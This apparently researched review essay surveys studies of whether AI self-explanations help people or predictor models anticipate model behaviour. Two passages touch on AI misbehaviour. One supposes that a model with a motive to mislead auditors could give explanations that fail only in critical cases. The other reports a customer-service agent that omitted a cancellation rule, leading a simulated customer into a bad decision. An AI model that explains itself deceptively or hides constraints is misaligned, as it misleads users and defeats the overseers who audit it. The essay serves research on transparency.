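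Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved, although a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

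Some prediction errors are unavoidable because models answer partly at random. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would achieve a normalised gain of 78 percent. The model's explanations produced a gain of 36 percent, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent.

These questions were fairly ordinary, but people often want an explanation because a model has done something odd. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misread a line of code that picks a random number, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the code's two inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and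 "b". Someone who knew that the names caused the mistake could predict when the model would repeat it.

The researchers trained two models to explain such behaviour in their own words. On new cases, the explanations helped weak predictor models but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A strong predictor model given any of three tools that read a model's internal activity was no more accurate than one that saw only the conversation. The result for self-explanations comes from specially trained models, so it does not directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, but it is a reason to doubt that the gains they found extend to surprising behaviour.

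The kind of explanation can also matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about short passages and GPT-5-mini predict their answers. Seeing the step-by-step reasoning that a model wrote before answering raised prediction accuracy by 18 to 24 points, compared with only 3 to 4 points for a justification written afterwards. In one case, the predictor had invented a founding date for the "Office of Eastern Medicine". The model had written in its reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, so the predictor correctly switched to expecting no answer. Chen and colleagues had found no clear difference between the two kinds, perhaps because their questions did not depend on a passage that a model could quote in its reasoning.

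Developers can train a model to give reasoning that makes its answers easier to predict, but the benefit so far is small outside narrow tests. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) improved another model's predictions of those answers by only about 2 points on general related questions.

### Useful without being true

Mayne and colleagues treat better prediction as evidence of faithfulness. Their strongest support is a comparison in which they replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five model families:

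| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But in the same results, the other model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though that model had no access to the computation it was explaining. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from sensible reasoning about the case, which any capable model can supply.

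Two other results support this. Hong and Roth found that reasoning written by Llama 3 raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24 points and of predictions about other models by 18 points. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on the same records of how one of them behaved. That model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did.

Conversely, a perfectly faithful account can be useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights describe the computation completely, but nobody can predict an answer by reading them.

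Whether faithfulness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how a model will classify the next patient can use an explanation that usually predicts well, whatever its source. That isn't enough for an auditor checking for hidden motives, because a model with a reason to mislead could give explanations that predict its behaviour well in every case except the important ones. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear reason to misreport, and they warn that an average gain may not give enough assurance when a single failure could be dangerous.

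### People gain more confidence than accuracy

People seem to benefit less than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of a related answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, though seeing the question a second time may account for some of that increase.

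The participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help. Asked whether schools guarantee pupils lunch, GPT-4 mentioned in its explanation a programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. A participant could apply the eligibility condition directly to the next question. Explanations helped less when the new question changed a condition that the explanation did not mention. They could also distract people. One compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

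Language models acting as predictors gained far more than people did from the same kinds of explanation, about 31 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but those people had passed an exam and followed a strict rule about what an explanation implied. Ordinary readers have no such rule, so the large gains measured with model predictors may not carry over to them.

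### What readers miss in reasoning text

Many newer models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, which some users want to see. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a passage influenced later ones. To determine the actual influences, they removed one sentence, kept the rest and had the model rewrite the next sentence with randomness turned off. If the meaning of that next sentence changed, they counted the removed sentence as an influence on it.

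In one passage, a model works out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Readers choose which of four earlier sentences influenced the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is a filler sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to plan its next step and did not restate the distance. The obvious choice is the sentence that mentions the 60 metres, but the model could probably do without it because the problem also gives the distance.

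Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 such questions. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 percent. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40 percent of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42 percent). People scored 38 percent on passages by DeepSeek-R1 but 21 percent, below chance, on those by Qwen-3.

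Technical background made no detectable difference. People who had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28 percent, and others scored 30 percent. People familiar with reasoning text did no better than others, and neither did frequent AI users. None of these categories measures training in AI, and Hong and Roth did not compare their volunteers by expertise, so it is still unclear whether an AI background helps people predict a model from its explanations.

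The test is also harder than most predictions users need to make. Readers had to identify what shaped the wording of one sentence, while users usually want to know what the model will answer or do. The models solved all of these school-level problems correctly, so a reader could fail the test and still predict every final answer. The results are good evidence that people misread reasoning text as a record of causes, but Levy and colleagues did not test whether the text helps people predict the model's behaviour.

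### Judging a model's abilities from one answer

People also predict a model without any explanation, by generalising from answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that this can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but, oddly, not basic calculus. A user works out that the first model can do only arithmetic, but assumes that the second can do all mathematics:

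| | Questions the user gives it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 arithmetic | 10 of 10 |
| Second model | 10 arithmetic, 10 basic calculus, 10 advanced calculus | 20 of 30 |

The second model can answer everything the first can, but a third of the answers the user gets from it are wrong because the user has misjudged which questions it can answer correctly.

To study how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task. In each, a person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and estimated again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate did not change. The researchers then trained a small language model to imitate these judgements. It predicted that people would change their estimates 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and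 32 percent after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues used the imitation to compare people's likely expectations with the results of eight real models. GPT-4 matched expectations best when a user needed to be only 50 percent sure before relying on it, but worst when a user needed to be 99 percent sure. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly. But the eight models' scores in the 99 percent case differed very little, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and today's models are much more capable.

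The imitation also suggested that a wrong answer to an easy question would make people doubt a model on hard ones. The experiment in which people bid to use a diagram tool found no clear sign of this, but it measured what people would pay rather than what they believed.

### Constraints left out of messages to users

A user can also make a bad decision because an agent leaves out a relevant rule. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. In one conversation, the customer wanted to remove a garden hose from an order, but the shop could cancel only whole orders. One version of the agent explained this, and the customer decided not to cancel. Another version, which had to write private notes before each step, asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning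 the rule, and the customer agreed.

The published extract from the second agent's notes lists the customer's requests and the details to confirm, but not the rule. It therefore does not support the conclusion that the agent noted the rule privately and kept it from the customer. The agent had access to the shop's policies, but may not have considered this one at that point.

To measure the effect of missing information, the researchers took failed conversations in which the agent had to write notes. They rewrote its last message before it first changed an order or booking, then let the conversation continue:

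| What the researchers added to the message | Wrong first actions corrected | Failed tasks that then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words with no new information | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| Content from the agent's own private notes | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Missing information from a successful attempt without notes | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Content from the notes of a successful attempt | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Adding the missing information corrected the first action about twice as often as adding empty words, but it hardly changed how many tasks succeeded. Conversations often went wrong again later. The agent's own notes from the failed attempt helped no more than empty words, which suggests that the notes often lacked the information the customer needed, so showing them to customers probably would not have solved the problem.

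The messages most often left out corrections of the customer's mistaken beliefs and constraints on what the customer could do. Li and colleagues also instructed agents to disclose such information before asking for a decision. Among agents that had to write notes, this raised task completion from 52.3 to 57.6 percent for GPT-4o and from 59.2 to 62.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. Real customers might gain more or less, since they can ask questions that a simulated customer would not ask but may also overlook a warning in a long message.
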